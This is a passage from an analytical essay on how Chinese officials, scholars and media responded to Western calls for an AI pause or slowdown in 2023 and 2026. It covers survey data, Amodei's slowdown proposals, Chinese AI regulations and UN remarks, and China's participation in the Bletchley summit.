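The reasons respondents gave for opposing or doubting a pause, as published by the researchers, hardly touch on foreign motives. Some respondents thought the benefits of large models outweighed the drawbacks, or that China could govern AI without halting it. Others thought nobody would stop. A few considered the models overrated and the fears meaningless. The closest any of them came to an accusation was the remark that calling for a pause "is just a show", and even this was a complaint that six months would change nothing. Rivalry between countries did come up, but as a reason to support the pause. The researchers report that 0.15 per cent of the 566 participants saw large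 models as dangerous because they could be a tool of national competition. That percentage works out to less than one person, so presumably a single respondent wrote it.

Of the same respondents, 90.81 per cent said ethics, safety and governance frameworks should be mandatory for every large model used in social services, as did 82.66 per cent of those who opposed the pause. The question did not specify whose rules, and most respondents probably had Chinese ones in mind, so their support may be consistent with the idea that safety rules are a way to hold back latecomers.

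The survey can't show how common the suspicion was in China as a whole. The researchers did not describe how they found their respondents. Of those respondents, 85.16 per cent had already used products based on large models, at a time when OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. The researchers also did not ask what respondents thought of the signers' motives. They chose which comments to summarise, and Zeng, the first author, had signed the letter himself. The survey is some evidence that the ploy argument was not the first thing Chinese people who followed AI thought of, but it is not evidence of what officials thought.

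Corvino and Li had a clearer method but studied a much narrower group. In April 2024 they surveyed 1,028 students, about half at Tsinghua and half at Peking University, through online forums open only to current students. They paid each respondent a small random sum and used IP addresses to screen out outsiders. Of the respondents, 43.29 per cent opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI systems, and 35.16 per cent supported it. American polls in 2023 found majorities of 51 to 61 per cent in favour of similar proposals.

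Optimism explains most of this difference. Four in five students expected AI to do more good than harm, and only 17.32 per cent worried that it could eventually threaten the human race. People who see little danger have no need to question the motives of those who warn about it. The students were not hostile to working with Americans either. In Corvino and Li's survey, 60.7 per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

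Like Zeng's survey, Corvino and Li's did not ask about motives. Their question also specified a worldwide pause, so respondents had no reason to fear that China would stop while America carried on. The students had to give their WeChat accounts to get paid, so some may have been careful on political questions. Their support for cooperation matched the government's position, and so did their support for government regulation of AI, at 85.3 per cent.

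### A slowdown with chip controls attached

The suspicion became official or nearly official in September 2026. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2026) describes two rounds of American calls to slow down that year. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said publicly that safety might require a slower pace. Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, and the government did not respond. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and within days China's foreign ministry and state newspapers had attacked it.

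The difference lay in what Amodei wrote about China. He proposed that each leading company first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies next agree to limit the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He promised that this would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". According to Sheehan and Zhuang, he warned that America could slow down only as far as its lead over authoritarian regimes allowed, and named the Chinese Communist Party as the main one. He also asked Washington to act against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that the United States "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China".

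The earlier example shows why the plan relied on chip controls. If the leader halves its speed for a year, it makes six months of progress instead of twelve, and a follower at full speed cuts an 18-month gap to 12. For the leader to slow down and keep its lead, the follower has to slow down too, and Amodei wanted chip controls to do much of the slowing. The pause letter did not mention China or export controls, and its halt would have affected the leader first. Chinese readers could find a wish to preserve the American lead in the text of Amodei's 2026 plan, but in 2023 they had to infer it from who had signed the letter.

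Amodei may still have sincerely feared AI while wanting to keep the lead. He argued that a runaway AI and a Chinese lead were both dangerous, and someone who believed both would propose much the same plan. But a Chinese official could not be expected to agree that a Chinese lead was dangerous. In the terms of securitization theory, Amodei named China as part of the threat while asking for its help against another part, which is a poor way to win over an audience.

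Asked about the essay on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He called on all parties to work together. In the remarks newspapers quoted, he did not discuss whether AI should develop more slowly, or deny that it was dangerous.

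A *Global Times* editorial was blunter, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true aim was to curb China's development and exclude the country from global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial also used the danger Amodei had described as an argument against his plan, saying that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control" in AI worldwide.

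A harsher official reply is harder to confirm. Stan, citing the *Global Times*, writes that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Sheehan and Zhuang's account of the official reaction mentions only the foreign ministry and state media. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a *Global Times* article from two days later, also quotes the foreign ministry but not the commerce ministry. The phrase sounds more like the newspaper's editorial line than like Guo's statement. Without the commerce ministry's own text, it is safer not to treat the remark as government policy.

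Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert whom Qi interviewed, said that leaders who find it harder to keep their lead "want everyone else to slow down", and predicted that no company would really slow down. According to Stan, Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, told the *Global Times* that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

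Ma's prediction may have been too cynical. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had been voluntarily slowing development of their most powerful models, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026).

The larger theory in Qi's article has a different flaw, which is that it counts opposite American policies as proof of containment, so no American statement could count against it. Donald Trump, the American president, had dismissed Amodei's call, and the Speaker of the House of Representatives said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. This should have cast doubt on the idea that the slowdown was an American strategy, but Qi's experts concluded that the calls to slow down and the refusals to do so both served to contain China.

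Chinese critics also disagreed about how far behind China was. Qi attributes American anxiety partly to the narrow gap between the best American and Chinese models, which a Stanford University index put at only 2.7 per cent. But Eric Xu, a chairman of the technology company Huawei, said the same week that Chinese laboratories could not yet perceive the risks that American ones were reporting, and should build faster. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, adds that a researcher at Oxford agreed with Xu's premise. Xu's argument was a reason to ignore the call to slow down, but it did not accuse the Americans of bad faith, since the risks they reported might be real.

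### Sceptics who did not need a plot

Many people outside the government shared the suspicion. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that the Chinese public generally saw the proposed slowdown as an American attempt to get ahead. It also quotes Shengyu Liu, a DeepSeek engineer, as saying he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. Outside mainland China, a professor at the University of Hong Kong called Amodei's essay "self-serving", and David Sacks, a former White House official for AI, called the proposal regulatory capture.

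Sheehan and Zhuang nevertheless argue that much of China's technology and policy community was sceptical about a slowdown without rejecting it outright. Many doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that his plan could work, objections that Americans were raising too. Some influential Chinese policy advisers told Sheehan and Zhuang privately that they were increasingly worried about the most advanced systems and interested in slowing down as one response. Readers can't check these conversations because the advisers are unnamed, but the public record fits them fairly well. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, another *Global Times* article hostile to Washington, Chen (2026) argues that a "winner" of the AI race could not escape the risks and that only cooperation would help.

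In mid-November, the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, went further. It warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*), but it did not call for a slowdown. A Chinese writer could evidently take the danger seriously and still reject the American call for a pause.

The remedy had not changed much by then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that month, Amodei (2026) welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, but still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He also called an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This second essay again connected safety with chips, which some Chinese critics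 had objected to before.

Gao Wen's objection was more basic. On 2 December 2026, at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong that Tsinghua University helped to host, he answered the American calls by saying "Development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, adds that he opposed restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another". Gao, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, wanted regulators to concentrate on making AI systems trustworthy. He almost certainly knew of the concern, since he co-wrote the 2021 paper on the dangers of self-improving AI. His quoted remarks don't accuse the Americans of a trick, and he could have given the same answer if Amodei had not mentioned China.

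## What did Chinese officials themselves say about AI risk in 2023?

Chinese officials said much less about the Western warnings in the spring and summer of 2023 than they did in 2026, when they answered Amodei within days. They did address the risks of AI in general at Politburo and national security meetings, in new regulations and at the United Nations. They raised different dangers each time, from subversive chatbots to weapons that kill without human orders. None of these official texts contains the word "extinction". China's ambassador to the UN came closest to the scientists' fears, because he wanted people to be able to stop an AI system in an emergency.

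### The Politburo and artificial general intelligence

The Politburo met on 28 April 2023, about five weeks after the date on the pause letter, to discuss the economy. The state news agency published two English summaries. In the shorter one, Xinhua's *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023), the leaders called for "attaching importance to artificial general intelligence" and for efforts to "ward off risks". In the longer one, Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), the wording on risk was "remaining on high alert against risks". South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated the same words as "take risk prevention into account". The Chinese phrase is routine, and the milder translations are closer to it than the alarming "high alert".

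The sentence belongs to a passage on industrial policy and comes straight after a call for more charging points for electric cars. The leaders did not specify which risks they meant. In the same summary they also wanted to "prevent and defuse risks" among small banks, so we can infer little from the word alone. They may have been thinking of what chatbots might say about politics, since the internet regulator had published its draft rules earlier that month. The Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the leaders could have been talking about products like ChatGPT.

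The sentence was still new. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Heide wrote that earlier plans had rarely mentioned general systems. He took the April summary as a sign that senior leaders' views were changing, but he mainly saw a growing interest in building such systems, with a shortage of computing power as a major obstacle. The South China Morning Post emphasised the part of the sentence about risk and reported that the leaders had gone public with their concerns. Both readings are fair, but the leaders put development first and mentioned the risks briefly at the end.

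### The National Security Commission on 30 May

Xi Jinping chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission on 30 May, the day the extinction statement came out. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), the meeting called for officials to protect "political security" and strengthen the "security governance" of online data and AI. Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures* (2023) covered both the meeting and the extinction statement, and mentioned that Elon Musk was visiting China at the time. A hurried reader could have thought that Xi was endorsing the scientists' warning.

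The timing was almost certainly a coincidence. Beijing is fifteen hours ahead of San Francisco, where the Center for AI Safety has its office, and the commission had two documents ready to adopt, so officials must have planned the meeting well before. One document was about a system for monitoring national security risks and giving early warning of them, and the other was about public communication on national security. Xinhua's summary doesn't indicate that either was specifically about AI.

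"Political security" is the Party's term for the security of its own rule. Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, puts it at the centre of the idea of national security Xi has promoted since 2014. When the commission mentioned AI in the same sentence as political security, it was probably worried that the technology could weaken the Party's control over information and public order. The meeting also told officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme-case scenarios" in China's security as a whole, including its relations with other countries. Although the phrase resembles the language of people who worry about human extinction, the summary does not connect it with AI.

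In the terms of securitization theory, China's leaders were already treating AI as a security matter on the day the extinction statement appeared. But they wanted to protect the Chinese state under Party rule, whereas the scientists wanted to protect humanity. A leader can be very worried about AI's threat to the state without having any opinion about whether it threatens humanity.

### Rules for chatbots

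Regulations are better evidence of a government's priorities than meeting summaries, because companies have to spend money to comply with them. On 10 July, the CAC and six other central regulators issued the final version of their rules on generative AI (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023). The rules took effect on 15 August. The science ministry signed them, though it had not co-signed the earlier rules on algorithms and synthetic media.

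China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Providers must also try to prevent discrimination, protect personal information, respect intellectual property and stop children from becoming addicted. Any service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment. A translation of the measures is available in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws and policies.

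None of the 24 articles deals with a system that escapes its developers' control. Such a provision would be hard to apply because the rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. The signers of the pause letter were worried about training, which happens before release. A Chinese laboratory could have trained a model far more powerful than GPT-4 without falling under these rules, as long as it did not offer the model to the public.

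The Chinese government considered political content, privacy and discrimination urgent enough to regulate in 2023, but its main AI regulation that year did not include loss of control. This omission does not prove that the regulators had considered the extinction argument and rejected it, since rules for consumer services are an unlikely place for a policy on superintelligence.

The regulators also wanted the industry to grow. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight. Article 6 encourages independent Chinese innovation in chips and software, and it encourages participation in writing international rules for generative AI. China had put its wish to help write those rules into domestic law three months before Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative.

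### A "stop button" at the Security Council

China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, gave the fullest official statement of the period on 18 July, when the Security Council discussed AI. He had just heard Zeng Yi warn of human extinction. He thanked Zeng and the other expert speaker, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and said their insights could help everyone understand the issues, but he neither repeated nor disputed Zeng's warning.

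In AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), Zhang first listed familiar concerns such as data privacy, false information, social inequality and disruption to employment. He thought misuse by terrorists or extremists would be a significant threat to international peace. He later warned against using AI to seek military superiority and against the deliberate or accidental misuse of AI weapons.

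Zhang came closest to the Western warnings under the heading of safety and controllability. He wanted governments to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that machines do not kill on their own. He asked for testing throughout an AI system's life, so that mankind has "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". He had already said that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse".

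Zhang seems to have accepted that people could lose control of an AI system if they do not prepare. His mention of autonomous killing suggests that he was thinking partly about weapons, but the stop button appears in a sentence about testing AI in general, and a government that saw AI as just another product would not need one. Bengio and Hinton start from the same premise but go on to argue that a system which has escaped control might kill everyone. Zhang did not go nearly that far. He called AI a technology at an early stage and said that whether it turned out good or evil depended on how people used and regulated it.

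He also said that leading technology companies should "avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". Taken literally, this was a call for restraint in research and went further than anything in the Chinese rules issued eight days earlier. But it would have placed little burden on China, because the leading companies in July 2023 were mostly American.

In the same speech Zhang accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing the technological development of others. He clearly meant the United States, and probably its export controls. He promised that China would "continue to prioritize development". Zhang had raised both the fear of losing control and the grievance over technology in a single speech, three months before the October initiative. The *Global Times* headline, *AI development highlights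 necessity of building a community with a shared future*, used Xi's favourite diplomatic slogan rather than either of these themes.

Zhang's speech and the July regulations leave little doubt that parts of the Chinese government were worried about AI. The evidence that any official accepted the claim about extinction is much weaker. It consists of the remarks about human control, and analysts disagree about what Chinese officials mean by that term.

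### How "human control" entered official language

The phrase "under human control" goes back to the ethical norms that the science ministry's expert committee published on 25 September 2021. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated them as *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The fourth of the six basic norms, on "controllability and trustworthiness", gives people the right to refuse an AI service, withdraw from it at any time and terminate the system's operation. The next sentence is "Ensure that AI is always under human control".

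In that setting, the sentence looks like the last item in a list of consumer rights. The committee's introduction refers to public worries about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* similarly described the norms at the time as protection for users that suited Beijing's wish to rein in its big technology companies. The committee set no penalties for breaking the norms, and told readers not to "underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks".

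Translation has made the phrase harder to interpret. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reproduces a translation from the website of Zeng Yi's research centre, says AI must be under "meaningful human control". Diplomats and campaigners use the term in the debate over autonomous weapons, where it means that a person must decide on an attack, not just approve a machine's choice. Neither CSET nor Sheehan uses the word "meaningful", so that version's translators probably added it. A foreign reader who saw only that version might think Chinese officials had taken a position in that debate.

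The 2021 norms gave users the right to end a system's operation. In his July 2023 speech, Zhang extended the idea, wanting mankind as a whole to have a stop button. Three months later, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative included almost the same sentence as the 2021 norms.

Sheehan thinks the sentence expresses a central concern of people who work on AI safety. He thinks its appearance in 2021 was the first hint that worries about the most advanced systems had reached Chinese policy, and that its appearance in Xi's initiative showed the top leadership had endorsed the principle. But he does not claim that the sentence proves the leaders feared a catastrophe.

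Alex Colville of the China Media Project does not discuss the phrase itself, but he argues that official talk of AI *anquan* puts the Party's political security first. His argument suggests a less reassuring interpretation, in which Chinese chatbots are already under firm human control, exercised by Party officials. He disputes both Sheehan's view and Jack Clark's remark that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, for exchange programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. Zhipu AI's and DeepSeek's chatbots named none and replied that the government was working hard to protect all ethnic cultures. Alibaba's chatbot recommended some programmes but also praised the government's work.

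Sheehan's reading fits the 2023 speech better than the 2021 norms. The context of the norms is users' rights, and nothing in the sentence shows that the committee was thinking of a machine that resists being switched off. Its chairman, Xue Lan, signed a warning about such machines two years later. Zhang's words are harder to explain as censorship, since censoring what a chatbot says about topics such as Taiwan doesn't require a stop button for "critical moments".

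But Colville is right about what the state required of companies. Article 14 of the July rules requires providers to stop generating illegal content when they discover it, and then to correct the model with further training. The rules do not require a provider to show that it could shut down a system acting against its instructions. An official may want both obedient chatbots and a way to stop a runaway machine, and "human control" is vague enough to cover both, but in 2023 only the first was a legal obligation.

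### State media and the government's silence

State media were friendlier to the Western warnings in 2023 than the newspaper attacks of 2026 would suggest. The first reports were mixed. On 2 April CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, ran *AI experts disown Musk-backed GPT pause campaign citing their research* (2023), a Reuters story about four experts who were unhappy that the pause letter cited their work. A day later China Daily's opinion column *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) supported the letter outright, arguing that a pause was "the only way for humanity to prevent high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable". The column's photo caption reported that leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause.

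The science ministry's newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*, published a similar view on 13 April. In *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity*, Gong (2023) wrote that the letter was not perfect, "but the spirit in which it is written is correct". Both writers mentioned risks to human survival, so writers could discuss the subject in state newspapers almost two months before the extinction statement. The same paper later covered a Beijing conference where Sam Altman of OpenAI called for equal limits on AGI in all countries (Science and Technology Daily, 2023). In that report, Huang Tiejun agreed that regulating AI would be a big challenge, "but that doesn't mean people can't manage AI".

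*Global Times* published an article by Zeng Yi, a signer of the extinction statement, five days after the statement's release. The article, which his International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance reposted as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), defended both the letter and the statement as "not aimed at impeding the development of AI". He seems to have expected people to suspect that they were. He was more worried about the near future than about superintelligence, because a system with no understanding of life and death could make a fatal mistake that people failed to notice in time. He also proposed a global AI safety committee open to every country.

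None of these writers called the warnings an American trick, and their pieces show that state editors considered the fear of extinction a respectable subject in the spring of 2023. But newspapers don't necessarily share the opinions of their guest writers, and all of these pieces appeared in English, with foreigners making up a large part of their audience. They are therefore poor evidence of what *People's Daily* was telling officials in Chinese.

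Journalists may well have asked China's foreign ministry about the letter or the statement, since it takes their questions on most working days. The Associated Press quoted no reply in its article of 31 May, and Sheehan's account of how Chinese views changed does not mention one. Xinhua's summary of the security meeting does not mention the extinction statement either.

The government's silence is weak evidence either way, because governments seldom answer open letters from private citizens abroad. Leaders who agreed with the scientists would have had a reason to say nothing, since journalists would have asked what China was going to stop doing. Leaders who disagreed might not have wanted to contradict the state-employed scientists who had signed, and undecided leaders would have had nothing to say. The government was silent again in the early summer of 2026, when American executives called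 for a slower pace. It had long since signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to catastrophic harm, so its silence then did not mean that it denied the danger.

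## How did China come to attend the Bletchley summit, and how was it treated there?

When Britain invited China to the summit at Bletchley Park, Chinese officials had to decide whether to discuss the most extreme warnings about AI with Western governments. They could have left an open letter unanswered, but the invitation required a reply. They accepted, and Vice-Minister Wu Zhaohui spoke in the opening session. The next day Britain announced a plan to test new AI models with nine other countries and the European Union, but not with China.

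### The dispute over the invitation

By mid-July, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, was facing calls to invite China, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023). His foreign secretary, James Cleverly, visited Beijing on 30 August and said that isolating China would be a mistake. Less than three weeks later, China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) complained that "anti-China forces" in London were spoiling the improvement in relations. A newspaper does not speak for the whole government, but the complaint suggests that, six weeks before the summit opened, somebody in Beijing wanted China to participate fully.

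Britain invited China despite a row over spying that included the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, as AJ Bell's *China invited to Rishi Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* reported. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, confirmed on the morning of 26 October that China had accepted, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). He added that ministers would wait and see whether Chinese officials came.

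Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wanted him to withdraw the invitation. City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes her letter. She wrote that the Chinese state had used technology to help it oppress millions of people, and that it regarded AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She reminded Sunak that in 2020 Dowden had decided to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G network. Finally, she argued that an agreement would be worthless because China had a "cavalier attitude to international law" and no reasonable person expected it to keep its word.

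Other Conservatives were divided. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) quotes the former party leader Iain Duncan Smith, who thought that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". Bob Seely, another critic of Beijing, considered the invitation broadly good news. He admitted that the Chinese might learn what everyone else was doing and then do their own thing, but he did not want to shut them out before the conversation had started.

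Before Truss's letter emerged that day, Sunak had given a speech on AI that answered the general objection to inviting China. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the extinction statement but told people not to lose sleep over it. He argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He said that inviting China might not have been easy, but it was right.

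Sunak and Truss were partly talking about different kinds of agreement. Sunak wanted all the countries at the summit to agree on a first international statement about the nature of the risks, and on a panel of experts to keep it up to date. A country can't break a statement about risks the way it can break an arms treaty, so Truss's argument was weak against that part of his plan. It would be much stronger against including China in work that depended on trust, such as testing models for their usefulness in cyberattacks.

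Her general claim, that agreements with Beijing are not worth having, is harder to settle. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China's use of computer vision for surveillance at home was "perhaps somewhat counter to the values" in many international agreements it had signed. Robert Trager, also at Oxford, pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons without having good relations. Bill Drexel doubted that China would do the same, saying American diplomats had often found that Beijing put its wider contest with America ahead of common problems such as climate change. Trager's example is a fair answer to the claim that rivals can never cooperate, but the nuclear treaty included inspections, and nobody at Bletchley was proposing inspections of AI laboratories.

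Britain had reasons besides the danger of AI for wanting China there. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), a comment published two days before the summit, connected the invitation with Britain's ambition to lead the world in regulating AI. Several leaders of the G7, the group of large Western economies and Japan, were apparently not coming, and China's presence would make the event more important. Britain may therefore have invited China partly to raise its own standing, the same motive some observers suspect China had for attending.

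Chinese attendance remained in doubt almost to the end. Sunak told reporters on 26 October that he could not be completely certain China would come. Chatham House thought Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute, particularly after the new American chip rules. Yet *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023) reports that the governments had agreed on the text of the Declaration before the summit opened. British officials must therefore have been settling the wording with Beijing while ministers were still saying in public that they did not know who would attend. Sunak later recalled that some people had told him he would never get an agreement with China.

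### Who came from China

Reuters reported on the Monday before the summit that Wu would lead the delegation and that foreign ministry officials would join him. Wu was enthusiastic about AI. At a conference in Beijing that summer he had suggested that ChatGPT would bring about a "new industrial revolution", according to the introduction to *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, a translation by the American think tank CSIS.

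The official list of attendees, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names organisations rather than people. Besides the Chinese government, it includes four from mainland China: the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation whose head had signed the extinction statement. It does not list any Chinese university, including Tsinghua, where most of the Chinese scientists who signed the two October texts work, or Baidu, which had built China's best-known chatbot. Alibaba and Tencent attended as guests and only governments were signing, so attending did not commit the companies to anything.

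The most prominent Chinese scientist there was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had warned the Security Council in July about the risk of human extinction. The British had him chair a discussion on unpredictable leaps in AI's abilities. According to the summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants warned that the developer of an open-access model, which anyone can download, can't withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. They also thought the promise of benefits didn't justify rushing safety tests. The summaries don't attribute views to individual speakers, so these aren't necessarily Zeng's.

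In the discussion on loss of control, led by a Singaporean minister, participants considered "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of frontier AI development, though they agreed that existing models posed no existential risk. The summary does not show whether any Chinese delegate took part.

### Wu Zhaohui's speech

Wu spoke in the opening session, and the British and American press quoted him from an official translation. He began by saying that China was willing to "enhance our dialogue and communication in AI safety" with all sides and to help build an international mechanism for governing AI, as Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters. This committed China to very little, but two weeks after the new chip rules, and with the American commerce secretary listening, he could have refused even to offer talks. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, called China's decision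 to attend a "massive" gesture, according to NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023).

Wu came closest to the Western warnings when he spoke about risk. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes him as saying that countries should ensure that "AI always remains under human control" and set up "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". Both points came from the initiative that Xi Jinping had announced on 18 October, so Wu was repeating settled policy. The scientists at Ditchley Park had asked for something similar the day before, but in much more detail, including outside audits and red lines.

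Wu also said that China developed AI for good "on the condition of ensuring social security". The phrase is probably a translation of *shehui anquan*, in which *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and does not refer to welfare payments. He did not mention extinction or catastrophe in any of the remarks that reporters quoted. The nearest equivalent is the delegation's official position, reported in Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, that the governance of AI affects "the fate of all of humanity". The delegation wanted countries to give equal importance to development and security, much as Chinese regulators had done in their July rules.

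In the rest of the speech, Wu responded to Western policy. He called for countries to share knowledge about AI and to make the technology available to the public "on open source terms". Drexel told Henshall that open release had historically been normal and that China benefited from it, but that some people in the West were moving away from it for fear of misuse. China benefits because a company that can download a finished model needs far fewer chips than one that has to train its own. Wu's support for open release put him at odds with many of the scientists who had issued the warnings, including Chinese ones. The signers at Ditchley wanted governments to register even open-source copies of powerful models, and the participants in Zeng's discussion worried about the openness Wu recommended.

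Wu then said that countries "regardless of their size and scale have equal rights to develop and use ...". Drexel thought this alluded to the American chip restrictions, and he was probably right. An American official could reply that the right to develop AI doesn't include a right to buy American chips. But Wu was also addressing developing countries, including Kenya, Rwanda and Indonesia, which had sent delegates to the summit. China itself has little reason to worry about its size. According to Gale and Xing, Wu wanted the Global South to have more say in governing AI. Xinhua reported that his delegation used the summit to promote Xi's initiative.

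Wu's speech made much the same points as Zhang Jun's at the Security Council in July, but he put the complaint about American policy more politely. In the passages that the press reported, he did not name the United States or accuse anyone of forming exclusive clubs. That accusation would have fit the next day's events better.

### What happened on the second day

Britain had never planned to keep all the delegates together. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the programme published on 16 October, divides the second day into two tracks. Sunak would meet "a small group of governments, companies and experts", while Donelan would meet ministers from other countries to agree on next steps. Forrest and Devlin reported on 26 October that Chinese officials would not be invited to the second day, which was for like-minded countries. Dowden was vaguer on the first day of the summit, telling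 Bloomberg TV that there were "some sessions" for like-minded countries, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join".

Sunak's track had two sessions, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023). In the first, he and a few senior representatives of governments and international bodies would discuss priorities for the next five years. In the second, the heads of AI companies would join a discussion of testing. Afterwards, Sunak announced that "like-minded governments and AI companies" had agreed to test new models before their release. The same day, Sandle, Coulter and colleagues wrote for Reuters that the second day's talks had not included China's representatives.

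On Friday, China's science ministry contradicted them, telling Reuters that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on Thursday. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023) added that he had not appeared in the official handshakes or the group photograph. When Reuters asked why, the ministry told it to contact the British. A British spokesperson would not comment on individual countries' participation.

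Reuters treated the ministerial meeting and Sunak's meeting as the same event, which made the two governments' accounts look incompatible. The programme suggests that both could be true, because Wu could have attended Donelan's track with the other ministers and missed Sunak's. Another collection of summaries by the UK government, also called *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), describes three roundtables on the second day, chaired by Dowden, Donelan and Cleverly. At one that Donelan chaired, ministers discussed a scientific report on the risks of AI and asked countries to nominate experts for it. All the countries at the summit, including China, agreed that day to support the report, so a Chinese minister would have had an obvious reason to attend that roundtable.

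This is the most likely account, but no public document proves it. The British summaries do not list the countries at each roundtable, and China's ministry did not say which meeting Wu attended. The firm facts are that the ministry said he was there on Thursday, he did not appear at the public events, and the list of governments in the testing agreement does not include China. Neither government had much reason to clear up the confusion. Sunak had critics in his own party who would have disliked a photograph of him with a Chinese minister, and Beijing would not have wanted people to think that Britain had sent China's delegate home early.

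Reuters mentioned several possible explanations for China's low profile. One was protocol, since Wu was only a vice-minister and Sunak's guests included the American vice-president and the president of the European Commission. Protocol could explain the photograph but not the testing agreement, because a junior minister can commit his government to a plan it supports. It is also hard to reconcile with the dates, because Forrest and Devlin reported the plan to leave China out four days before the press learned that Wu was coming, although British officials may have known his name earlier.

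A second possibility is that China refused to join the testing agreement, but without evidence that Britain offered it a place, there is no good reason to say so. The science ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to it. That could mean Chinese officials had seen the proposal and turned it down, but the reporter had assumed a refusal in asking the question. A ministry that had never received the proposal might also have said nothing, to avoid admitting that nobody had asked China to join.

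There is much more evidence for the remaining explanation, that Britain chose to leave China out. It fits the programme, the newspaper report of 26 October and Dowden's remark, all of which came before the testing agreement. Sunak also more or less confirmed it. When a journalist asked why China had not been invited to discuss testing, he did not dispute that it had been left out. According to Sandle and colleagues, he answered that it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit, and that Britain engaged with China where it could while protecting itself against risks. He said he had got what he wanted from China, which was for it to attend and to sign.

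### Outside the testing agreement

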